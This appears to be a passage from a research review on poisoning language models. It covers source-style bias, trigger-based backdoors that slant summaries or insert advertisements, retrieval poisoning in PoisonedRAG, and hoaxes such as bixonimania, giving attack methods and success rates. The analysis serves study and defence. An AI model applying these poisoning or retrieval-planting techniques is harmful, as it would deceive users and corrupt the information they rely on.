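Conflicting documents can influence a model unequally, even when there are equal numbers on each side. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on ten biographies of each of 1,000 fictional people. For each person, five biographies gave one set of facts in one style, and five gave a conflicting set in another style. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to short statements of each version.

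The model gave the newspaper-style version of a fact a higher probability than the social media version in 60.7% of comparisons, and a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9%. It favored the version from correctly spelled text over the one from badly spelled text in 59.5%. Newspapers and scientific reports scored about the same. The preference for newspapers over novels varied with the type of fact, and was 80.1% for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. In the Pythia family, larger models preferred newspaper style more strongly. These percentages don't measure how often a chatbot would give each answer.

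Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style if text in that style usually agrees with the rest of the training text. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts to two groups of invented newspapers and added neutral biographies that supported one group or the other. When the biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference. When nine in ten supported one group, the model preferred that group's facts, even about people the added biographies did not cover. The same method could remove or even reverse the preference for newspapers over novels.

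An attacker could exploit both results. A model should be somewhat more likely to learn a false claim written like a news report than the same claim in a misspelled forum post. If the attacker also planted pages that agreed with a fake news site, a model might learn the site's other claims more readily. These are inferences, because the study further trained a finished model on synthetic biographies and did not test whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

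*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model later learns from it. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about the aliases. Other training examples linked each alias to a famous person. One random string marked the links that fitted the answers, and another marked those that contradicted them. The strings had no prior meaning, so the model could learn which one was reliable only from the data.

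In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions that could confirm or contradict them. The model then answered questions about an alias better if the statement about it contained the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs with different random choices. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

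The model still learned something from the unreliable source. In the first stage, its answers about aliases with contradictory statements were slightly worse than those about aliases with no statement. The effect was also fragile, disappearing when the real name came before the alias. In one test, the model learned more from a new string than from the one that had proved reliable, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

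*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examines which sources models prefer when equally plausible facts conflict, using sources such as newspapers, governments and social media. Its design has to control for the position of each option, because a model may favour an answer for its position rather than its source.

### Different wordings of one question

Even an unpoisoned model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when it is reworded. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) distinguishes this from missing knowledge, since the correct answer suggests that the model has learned the fact but can't retrieve it reliably.

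Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured inconsistency in 13 models without sampling, so any change in a model's answer had to come from the question's wording. GPT-4.1 mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed those that were too similar to the original or had a different meaning. Human reviewers agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample of paraphrases had exactly the same meaning as the original. For factual questions, the researchers graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

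The table shows the share of questions for which a model's grade varied across wordings. The last column shows how often the grade for the original question differed from the most common grade.

| Model | SimpleQA, more than one grade | TruthfulQA, more than one grade | TruthfulQA, original differs from majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 28% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 26% | 14% |
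| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 30% | 19% |

The low figures for the last two models on SimpleQA don't indicate reliable knowledge. In a related test on part of SimpleQA, these models declined to answer 97% and 95% of the questions, so they were consistent mostly because they kept declining. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the same question received different grades for a third of the questions. Churina and colleagues poisoned models from the same family, and those models were probably already quite inconsistent before the poisoning.

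Overall accuracy did not reveal most of these changes. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, accuracy was the same whether the researchers used the original questions or the majority result from all wordings. The two grades differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the Qwen3 family, larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning were more consistent, but still not fully consistent.

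The grades can miss contradictions or exaggerate them. A model that named Lyon as the capital of France in one reply and Marseille in another would count as consistent, because both answers are incorrect. One that gave a wrong answer and then declined to answer would count as inconsistent, although it never contradicted itself. Multiple-choice tests record which answer the model chose. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models chose at least two different options for 15% to 30% of questions when each was asked in its original wording and five paraphrases.

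Poor paraphrases can also make a model look less consistent than it is. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a model wrote paraphrases without seeing the correct answers and changed a question about someone's nationality into one about ethnic background. Accuracy on such paraphrases was 27.4%, compared with 37.0% on the original questions. Faghih and colleagues' checks should have removed most of these cases.

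When a model paraphrased the question before answering, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but mostly because they declined less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

None of the 13 models was deliberately poisoned, but all learned from large text collections that probably contain some falsehoods. These figures are therefore a baseline for ordinary models, and can't show how consistent a model would be if all its training documents were true.

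### Different formats and requests for an explanation

*Layer of Truth* shows that a planted claim can appear in some formats and not in others. Churina and colleagues trained a model on passages saying that hockey players hit a ball back and forth, then asked it in ten ways what the players hit. The table compares the original model with the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) at which the answer had changed. JSON is a structured format that other software can read.

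| Format | Original model | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Puck | Ball |
| Reworded question | Hockey puck | Ball |
| One short sentence | Puck | Ball |
| True or false: it is a ball | False | Describes a quiz with "ball" as the answer |
| Yes or no: is it a puck? | No | Talks about going to the rink, then says "ball" |
| Sentence to complete | Puck | Describes a hard rubber disc |
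| One word only | Names the puck in a full sentence | Describes a hard rubber disc |
| Question beginning "As of today" | Puck | Describes a small, hard disc |
| Multiple choice | Hockey stick, which was not an option | Disc |
| JSON | "The answer is 42" | A remark about celebrating |

The false answer appeared in five of the ten formats. In three others, the model described a puck accurately without naming it. A user who asked the direct question would conclude that the model had lost the fact, while one who asked it to complete a sentence might notice nothing wrong.

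According to the paper, the original model answered "puck" across formats, but the paper's examples show mistakes in the yes-or-no, multiple-choice and JSON versions. Poisoning can't explain these mistakes, and it may not explain all the later formatting failures either. Several of the broken replies sound like social media, so the style of the training text may have caused them, as with the explanations that broke down. The examples also cover only one question, at the point when its answer first changed.

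Asking for an explanation can expose a different kind of inconsistency. One 7B model explained that 5 × 6 is 25 because you add 5 to itself six times. That is roughly the right method, and it would have given 30. The model that put the Lusitania in place of the Titanic also said that the White Star Line built the Lusitania. That company owned the Titanic, so the model seems to have attached facts about one ship to the name of the other. When Churina and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, early poisoned copies produced reasoning that supported the false answer.

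Chat models often go along with what a prompt asserts, so an unpoisoned model might also have given some of the explanations for false answers supplied in the prompt. The published examples come only from poisoned models.

### Different languages

Churina and colleagues trained models on false claims in English, then asked them the same questions in English and Russian. A native speaker translated the questions and answers by hand. As training continued, correct answers became less common in both languages. The models increasingly gave the planted false answer in English, while more of their Russian replies matched neither the correct answer nor the planted one.

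This is plausible because each English passage directly raises the probability of an English token such as "Marseille". The Russian name consists of different tokens, so its probability changes only to the extent that the two languages use the same parameters. Damage to the correct answer may therefore carry over into Russian more easily than the specific replacement does.

But a model trained for 12,000 steps on English posts and articles may also have become worse at answering in Russian. The researchers don't report how a model trained on true English passages answers in Russian, which would help to separate the two effects. The experiment also tested only one pair of languages in one direction, so it doesn't show what happens when false text in a smaller language conflicts with correct text in English.

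### Different versions of the model

A provider can also change an answer by updating the model. The checkpoints in *Layer of Truth* are like successive versions of a model. Suppose the difference for one question followed the 3B model's average, which fell during training on entirely false passages. Two replies at a temperature of 1 would disagree 47% of the time at step 100, less than 2% at step 1,161 and about 0.1% at the end, so the chatbot would become more consistent as it became less accurate.

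At a ratio of 50%, the average difference was still −0.6 halfway through training and reached only −1.5 at the end. By the same calculation, these values give disagreement rates of 46% and 30%. A chatbot is most inconsistent when the two answers are equally likely, so a user who gets conflicting answers may be seeing one answer replace the other. Either answer can replace the other, because an update with enough correct text would also take the difference through zero.

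Narrow training can make a model worse even when the training sentences are true, as it did in Tian and Rizoiu's exam tests, so a changed answer doesn't show that the new training text was false. Providers may also change the temperature, the standing instructions or the documents the system retrieves, and a user can't easily tell these changes from a new model.

Researchers would have to ask a model the same questions many times before and after training on false text, and repeat the test with a copy trained on true text, to measure how much inconsistency poisoning adds. Published measurements of this kind are hard to find. Churina and colleagues compared answers at successive checkpoints, but they do not report repeated samples of the same reply. Pham and colleagues came closer by comparing models trained with and without contradictions, but they measured entropy and took answers only at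 a temperature of zero. The disagreement rates calculated here are therefore predictions from the models' probabilities, and repeated questioning could prove them wrong.

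## How poisoned training distorts summaries

When a chatbot summarises a document, the user supplies the facts, so the model has less need of its memory. Poisoned training can still spoil the result. Take an invented news item:

"Velia Rail said on Tuesday that its new line from Paris to Lyon would open in June, a year late. The line will shorten the journey by 20 minutes. The delay cost Velia €40 million, and two passenger groups have complained about higher fares."

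The table judges three bad summaries of it, assuming that the article is accurate.

| Summary | Faithful to the article? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "Velia's new line will link Lyon with Marseille, the French capital, from June." | No, because the article names Paris | No |
| "Passengers will soon enjoy faster trips to Lyon on Velia's impressive new line." | Only partly, because the praise is an addition | Nothing is plainly false, but the delay, the cost and the complaints are missing |
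| "Velia Rail said on Tuesday that its new line from Paris to Lyon would open in June, a year late." | Yes, word for word | Yes, but it omits everything after the first sentence |

If the article itself had called Marseille the capital of France, a summary that changed it to Paris would be true but unfaithful.

Researchers often grade summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words they share with a summary written by a person. For ROUGE-1, they double the number of shared words and divide by the total number of words in the two summaries. Suppose the human summary is "Velia's new line from Paris to Lyon will open in June". Replacing Paris with Marseille leaves 10 of the 11 words unchanged, so the false version scores 20/22, or 0.91. "A faster train service to Lyon starts this summer" is accurate but shares only two words, so it scores 4/20, or 0.20. A poisoned model can therefore get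 facts wrong and still keep a good ROUGE score.

### Slanting articles that mention a chosen name

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained a model to summarise most articles normally but slant its summary of any article that mentioned a chosen name. The name is an unusual trigger because journalists use it in their ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't need to write or alter the articles.

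The researchers had no slanted summaries for the model to imitate, so they used a second model, a sentiment classifier, to grade each summary during training. The classifier takes words as input, but a summariser produces probabilities for the possible words at each position. Choosing one word at each position would have prevented the training algorithm from calculating how the summariser's parameters affected the grade, so the researchers gave the classifier a blend of all the possible words, weighted by their probabilities.

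Training balanced four goals. On articles with the name, it rewarded summaries that the classifier judged to have the desired slant and, with less weight, summaries that matched the human version. On articles without the name, it rewarded matching the human version and, with less weight, avoiding the slant. When the researchers dropped the two lower-weighted goals, nearly every summary of an article with the name counted as positive, but their ROUGE-1 score fell almost to zero because the model had learned to get a positive classification without summarising the article.

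The main tests used BART, an older summarisation model with 140 million parameters, and about 204,000 BBC articles. When an article contained the trigger name, 41.2% of the original model's summaries were positive, compared with 65.3% of the slanted model's. ROUGE-1 fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 on a scale of 100. When the name was absent, 40.3% of the slanted model's summaries were positive, so tests on ordinary articles would not have exposed the slant. The team could also make the model favour a theme instead of a positive tone. In one version, the share of summaries that implied a success rose from 14.6% to 43.4%.

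One article described the waste heaps that old shale mines had left around Livingston, Scotland. The slanted summary instead described "a strong sense of optimism about the future" on the banks of the River Clyde in West Lothian, which the Clyde doesn't run through. This summary still scored 37.3 on ROUGE-1, higher than the original model's 32.1.

About a third of the summaries of articles containing the name were not positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that the effect depended on where the name appeared, and that some bad news has no coherent positive summary. The effect also varied between collections, from 2.5 percentage points on one set of news articles to 24.1 on the BBC articles. The same classifier guided the training and measured the slant, so human readers might have noticed less of a difference.

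This attack requires control of the whole training process, but the researchers also tried a version that needs only access to the data. They had the slanted model write summaries, kept 79,960 of the more convincing ones and added them to the original collection, making up 28% of the total. A new model trained on this mixture gave positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the name appeared, an increase of 12.5 percentage points. That is about half the effect of the direct method, despite the large share of poisoned examples.

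### Reversed meanings and copied sentences

Poisoned summaries can change a model's behaviour without any trigger. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, fine-tuned three summarisation models, BART, T5 and Pegasus, on 2,000 examples from each of two collections, one of news and one of scientific papers. They estimated which examples had the most influence on each model and replaced the summaries, but not the source documents, in 50 to 1,000 of them (2.5% to 50% of the 2,000).

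Some of the replacement summaries reversed the meaning of the originals. At 5% poisoned examples, the models' summaries changed slightly, and at 30% all three models behaved very differently. After training with 10% poisoned examples, a model summarised a report of a rare-book theft in London by keeping many details of the robbery but negating nearly all of them. It wrote that thieves had not stolen the books, cut holes in the roof or used ropes.

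Other replacements added abusive remarks, which noticeably affected the models once these replacements made up about 15% of the examples. The poison also worked on models other than the one used to select the examples. When the researchers selected examples with BART, T5 reversed 23% of its news summaries at a poison level of 10%, and 80% at a level of 20%.

All three models normally write abstractive summaries, which restate the source in new words. After training on the reversed summaries, they also shifted towards extractive summaries, which reuse the source's sentences. The shift began at 7.5% poisoned examples for BART and 10% for T5 and Pegasus. Thota and Nilizadeh do not know why it happened.

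They measured copying by matching each summary sentence with the most similar sentence in the source and averaging the similarity scores. A close paraphrase or a copied sentence with "not" added can also score highly. The book-theft summary would probably look extractive even though it contradicts its source, so a high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) repeated the test on nine models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 and Vicuna 13B. Before poisoning, the similarity scores were 0.68 to 0.71 for the four older models and 0.59 to 0.63 for the five newer ones. With 10% poisoned examples, they rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. The newer models copied less before poisoning but showed the same shift.

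This study added a subtler kind of poison, in which GPT-5-mini changed one fact in each selected training summary, such as a name, date or number, and kept the wording and length almost the same. These summaries increased copying more than reversed ones did. The main results cover copying and ways to detect and undo the poisoning, not how often the finished models got facts wrong.

Poisoning also made omissions more likely. Small changes to a document's opening sentences, such as typing errors or paraphrases, made models leave those sentences out more often, and by this measure poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones. But a missing point is weak evidence of poisoning, because clean models omit things too. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 included the opening sentences of the first document in 92.7% of its news summaries. When the researchers moved that document to the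 end, the figure fell to 21.7%.

### Advertisements and padding from chat models

More recent experiments started with models that already followed instructions. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on about 10,000 examples covering 20 tasks. Only 25 of the examples, or 0.25%, were poisoned. Each of these paired a request to summarise a product review with a reply that included an advertisement for an invented company.

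After training, the model advertised an invented company in 69.4% of its review summaries and never in the other tasks tested. In one review, a customer complained that a glass product had broken and cut their feet. The summary reported this accurately, then suggested shopping with the invented company instead. Checking only whether the summary described the complaint correctly would not have caught the advertisement.

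The researchers then used this model as the "teacher" in distillation, training a smaller "student" model on its replies. The student put the advertisement in 76.9% of its review summaries, although the attacker had added nothing to its training data. The paper describes this as amplification, but the reported margins were about 10 points for the teacher and 7 for the student, over three runs. The results show that the bias passed to the student, but they don't reliably show that it grew stronger in this task.

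A poisoned summary can also be faithful and true. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a trigger to make summaries longer, which can raise costs because many providers charge for each output token. They fine-tuned four Qwen3 and Gemma3 models and poisoned 2% of the examples that asked for a brief summary by pairing each with a long one. The trigger then made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and summaries of news 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In clean models, the trigger changed the length by less than 7%.

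The extra text was mostly accurate. Another language model rated the smallest model's legal summaries 4.36 out of 5 for consistency with the source, compared with 4.34 when the user had asked for a long summary. In a second version of the attack, the trigger was an ordinary way of asking for a short summary, and other words with a similar meaning also produced much longer summaries. Honest users could therefore trigger the attack by accident and pay for text they had asked the model to leave out.

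Some slants may be harder to plant in a chat model than others. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested positive and negative biases in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that the positive ones barely made the model more positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the opposite in their summariser, where the positive slant added 24.1 points and the negative one 14.8. The models' original tone may explain part of the difference, because a model that already writes favourably has little room to become more favourable.

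### What related tasks suggest about summaries

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models under many kinds of poisoning. Its three target tasks were writing a poem from a title, a story from a list of facts, and a longer story from a brief description of an event; none was summarisation. Ten poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones taught the models to mention a chosen year, animal, place or person.

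The attack became less effective as the prompt provided more text. On average, it succeeded in 39% of poems (average input of 3 words), 22% of stories based on event descriptions (35 words), and 12% of stories based on facts (56 words). A summariser usually receives far more text than this, which might make planted content harder to insert.

However, shorter outputs were easier to poison, and summaries are short. In one set of poem tests, the poisoning success rate fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 11% for 1,000-word outputs. The two tendencies have opposite effects on summaries, and the advertisements in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment show that a source text doesn't always keep planted content out.

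The method of fine-tuning made an even larger difference. Sun and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. When they compared the two methods, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when they updated every parameter. Li, Yang and colleagues also used LoRA, and Chaudhari and colleagues used it for their main tests. Their results may therefore overstate the risk for a developer who fine-tunes the whole model.

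Nearly all the direct evidence on summaries comes from studies of poisoned fine-tuning data, which is harder for outsiders to tamper with than web text. An attacker would have to publish a dataset that a developer chooses to use or, in the scenario Chaudhari and colleagues describe, pay some of the contractors who write training examples.

A product preference planted in web comments might also slant summaries if it survived chat training, but Graf et al. and Zhang et al. tested only answers to questions.

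### When memory and the source disagree

A model that has learned that Marseille is the capital of France may have to summarise an article that correctly names Paris. Its next word then depends on both its training and the article. As a simplification, suppose the two influences add up:

ΔLL = m + s

Here ΔLL is the log-likelihood difference between Paris and Marseille, m is the part that comes from training, and s is the part that comes from the source text. Let m be −4.5, roughly the average that Churina and colleagues found in a heavily poisoned model. The values of s in the table are invented.

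| What the article contains | s | Chance that the summary names Paris |
|---|---|---|
| The words "Paris, the capital" | 8 | 97% |
| A reference to "the capital" and a visit to the Louvre | 4 | 38% |
| A reference to "the capital" and no other clue | 0 | 1% |

Under these assumptions, the model follows the article when it can copy the answer and fills any gaps with what it learned in training. A user can reduce the risk by asking for a summary that adds no background. Even a correct addition is unfaithful in the strict sense if the article doesn't contain it.

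The two influences are less separate in real models, and the evidence on which one prevails is indirect. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a persuasive prompt could outweigh what a model had learned, but models trained on false documents usually kept to the false claim in a debate. In a debate the model has to judge which claim is right, whereas a summary only requires it to report what the page contains. A model might therefore summarize a correct page accurately and still give the false answer when asked directly.

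Following the page being summarized protects users from a falsehood the chatbot learned in training only if the page is right. A search chatbot that follows a false page it has fetched will repeat the page's errors.

None of the poisoning experiments described here directly tested what happens when a source article conflicts with a false fact the model learned in training. To test this, researchers would have to plant one false fact in a model, then ask it to summarise accurate articles that state the correct fact, hint at it or leave it out. Giving a clean copy of the model the same articles would show how many of the errors were ordinary hallucinations. The altered-fact examples in Thota and Nilizadeh's 2026 study come closest, but they paired each source with a summary that contradicted it, which could teach a model to change facts in general without teaching it any particular false claim.

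## Whether public cases come from training or from web search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a false claim from a page published the same day, without having been trained on it. News reports often describe such cases as poisoned AI, but they differ from cases where the model learned the falsehood in training. Taking the page down may correct an answer that came from a search, but it does not remove a learned falsehood from the model's parameters.

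### How a false page changes an answer within hours

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval as a two-step process. First, a program called a retriever converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings, and picks the few texts whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Second, the language model receives the question, those texts and an instruction to base its answer on them.

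A common way to compare two lists is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. Suppose the question's list is (0.9, 0.2), though real lists are much longer. A false passage that answers the question directly has the list (0.8, 0.3) and scores 0.78. A true passage that mentions the subject only in passing has the list (0.5, 0.6) and scores 0.57. The retriever ranks the false passage higher because the score measures similarity to the question, not truth.

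The simplified formula for summaries, ΔLL = m + s, also applies here. Suppose training has given a model a log-likelihood difference of m = 3.8 in favour of Paris as the capital of France, and a retrieved page naming Marseille contributes s = −8 (an invented figure). The total is −4.2, so at a temperature of 1 the chatbot names Paris 1.5% of the time. If another user's search doesn't return that page, s is zero and the same model names Paris 98% of the time.

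A false page can quickly affect a chatbot's answers through web search because it only has to enter the search system's index and match someone's question. Changing what the model has learned would take a new round of training.

### Five planted texts among millions

Zou and colleagues measured how well this works under controlled conditions. They used three collections often used to test question answering. Two came from Wikipedia and held about 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and the third held 8.8 million texts from web pages. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 write a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts supporting each wrong answer. The retriever passed the five best matches for each question to the model, which was PaLM 2 in the main tests.

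| Collection | Texts | Correct answers before planting | Planted answer given afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

These results assume an attacker who can't see the collection, the retriever or the model. Success rates ranged from 88% to 99% across eight models, including GPT-4. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the retriever made little difference on average. The team counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so the count could include replies that mention the answer only to reject it. When they checked replies to the Natural Questions set by hand, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%.

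Five planted texts make up about one in 536,000 of the texts in the smallest collection. The model receives only some of the collection, however, and on average 96% of the texts it received were planted. In training, by contrast, every honest document about a fact counts against the false ones.

The retriever returned a planted text for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and none of those answers changed. In the narrow training experiments, by contrast, learning false capitals also damaged a model's answers in a game.

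The team had adapted the planted texts to make them easy to retrieve. Texts that only stated the falsehood, as an ordinary misleading web page might, succeeded on 69% of questions from Natural Questions, 57% from MS-MARCO and 100% from HotpotQA. The lower rates were mostly because the retriever found fewer of the texts.

More elaborate systems were also vulnerable. Two designs that assess the retrieved texts or the model's use of them still gave the planted answer 73% to 87% of the time. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering gave the planted answer in 52% to 72% of cases. Zou and colleagues also tried four simple defences on the basic system.

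| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Reword the question before searching | Success fell from 97%, 99% and 91% to 87%, 93% and 79% |
| Reject texts with high perplexity | Catching most planted texts meant rejecting many genuine ones |
| Delete exact duplicates | No change, because the planted texts all differed |
| Retrieve 50 texts instead of five | Success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41% |

The last result is the most striking because only about a tenth of the 50 texts were planted. Using ten times as much text also makes each answer more expensive, and an attacker could respond by planting more texts.

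Getting false texts retrieved was easier in the experiment than it would be on the open web. Zou and colleagues put their texts directly into the collection, and their retriever ranked texts only by similarity to the question. A public search engine may also rank pages by how many other sites link to them or how reputable their publishers are. The success rates are therefore better evidence of what happens once false pages dominate the search results than of how easily a stranger can get them there.

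### Four tests

An outsider can't inspect a commercial model's training data, but can look for signs of where an answer came from.

| Test | Result that points to search | Result that points to training |
|---|---|---|
| Switch search off and ask again | The falsehood disappears | The falsehood remains |
| Compare the first false page's date with the model's training cut-off | The page is newer than the cut-off | The page is older, although search remains possible |
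| Open the pages the answer cites | A cited page contains the false claim | No cited page contains it, although the system may have used a page it didn't cite |
| Ask again after the page has gone | The falsehood disappears | The falsehood remains with search off |

Switching search off is the most direct way to test whether an answer comes from training. This is most reliable with an open model on the tester's own computer, because a company's product may fetch documents without showing it. Snoswell and colleagues ran something close to this test in their work on "vegetative electron microscopy", when they gave models a passage and recorded how the models continued it. The question also has to be neutral. "How common is this disease?" implies that the disease exists, and a chatbot may answer as if it does even if the name was not in its training data.

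A model's cut-off date is the last date its training text covers. Zou and colleagues give April 2023 as the cut-off for GPT-4's pretraining data. A model with that cut-off could not have learned about a hoax from 2024 in pretraining. But a provider can train a model further or replace it without changing the product's name, so the tester needs to know the cut-off of the version that gave the answer.

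Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that AI search tools sometimes link to a page that doesn't contain the information. A link is good evidence that an answer came from web search only if the page makes the same claim, preferably with the same unusual details.

The removal test is slow and easy to spoil. A search system may keep an old copy of a deleted page, and other sites may have repeated the claim. A learned falsehood may also seem to disappear because a new search result outweighs it or the provider has changed models.

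### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show how false text gets into language models. The disease supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not been peer reviewed.

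Anyone who read the papers should have noticed they were a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the supposed author's university and city didn't exist either.

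The order of events matters in deciding whether the chatbots got their information about the disease from training or from web search. The dates below come from To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, and Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Osmanovic Thunström begins the project |
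| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes bixonimania as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first paper appears |
| May 2024 | The second paper appears |
| April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |

Copilot answered 13 days before the date of the first paper, so the blog posts are the only known planted text it could have used. It may not have used any. Smithsonian magazine quotes it as saying that bixonimania "is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", which contains nothing specific to the hoax. A chatbot could have produced that sentence by accepting the name in the question.

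An answer from Google's Gemini that April is better evidence, because it gave excessive blue light exposure as the cause of bixonimania. Nobody could infer that from the name, so the planted text is the likely source. ChatGPT also told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease.

The timing suggests that the chatbots' answers came from web search rather than training. If the project began in March, a developer would have had to collect the text, train a model on it and release the model within about a month for it to have learned the disease by April. Zou and colleagues also list Microsoft's Bing and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, among the products that use retrieval.

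The small number of documents also suggests that Copilot's answer came from web search rather than training. Osmanovic Thunström's team published four documents in total, and only the two blog posts were online when Copilot answered. In the study that trained Qwen3-8B on false facts, a single document per fact had little effect. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than a commercial model and was trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect two blog posts to teach a chatbot a new disease.

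Osmanovic Thunström's explanation starts with training. She told Scientific American that she designed the project around Common Crawl because most language models learn from its archive. She expected so few mentions to have no effect, and was surprised to notice "immediately" that the chatbots had picked up both the blogs and the papers. We would expect an immediate effect from search. She also mentioned that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time, which fits the dates better than training does.

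Retrieval may also explain why the jokes didn't reveal the hoax to the chatbots. Retrieval systems often store documents in short pieces. Zou and colleagues, for example, divided Wikipedia into 100-word passages in one test. If a search system did the same with the papers, a model could have received the paragraph on symptoms without the sentence stating that the study was invented. Nobody has published the text that the chatbots retrieved, so it's also possible that they had the whole paper and ignored the warning.

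Accounts differ on how readily chatbots suggested the disease. To Vima describes a user who types in symptoms and receives a diagnosis of bixonimania. In Osmanovic Thunström's account, she described red eyelids and the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Some of the other published answers came from questions that already named the disease.

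### The paper that cited bixonimania

The hoax also misled people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India cited the false papers in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the article presented bixonimania as an emerging condition that affects pigmentation around the eyes. The journal retracted the article after the hoax came to light.

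She believes this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible through either web search or training, because a search system could now retrieve a journal article, and a developer collecting scientific papers could have included it in a training set. To measure the effect, she would have needed to ask the same products the same questions before and after the article appeared, and she describes no such comparison.

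By 2026, answers varied between products. Straight Arrow News, citing *Nature*, reports that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it as probably either made up or a fringe term. The *Cureus* article also called it "emerging", so Perplexity may have retrieved that article or a page based on it, though one shared word is weak evidence.

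ChatGPT's change of answer is harder to interpret. A newer model could have learned about the hoax in training, a search could have found a page that questioned the disease, or the model could have inferred from the odd name that something was wrong. None of these reports on the experiment describes a test with search switched off, which would have narrowed the possibilities.

The removal test no longer gives a clear result either. The preprint server has taken down both papers, but bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page and a good deal of press coverage, and a chatbot that recognises the name today could have found it there. If a model still presented the disease as real with search off, however, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the falsehood in training. An open model whose training data extend past May 2024 would suit the experiment.

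### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, Germain targeted web search. A search-optimisation specialist, Lily Ray, had told him that companies were influencing AI answers with articles on their own websites. He wrote a page on his personal site that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put himself first. This took him 20 minutes, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

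Training can't explain an answer that appears within 24 hours, so this case is much clearer than bixonimania. A cited page also points to web search in the case of Germain's second invention, a list he published of traffic police who were supposedly brilliant with Hula-Hoops. Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for the subject while interviewing him for Scientific American. Google's AI summary brought up his website and named two of his imaginary officers, including Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami.

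Germain's task was easy because a search system had little to return on the subject besides his page. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists. His result doesn't show that one page on a personal website could change an answer about the capital of France. Germain expects AI tools to do well on common knowledge, where very many sources agree.

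PoisonedRAG seems to contradict him, since its planted texts overturned answers that the models had usually got right. But those texts filled nearly all of the five places in the prompt. On the web, an attacker would first have to push many established pages out of the results.

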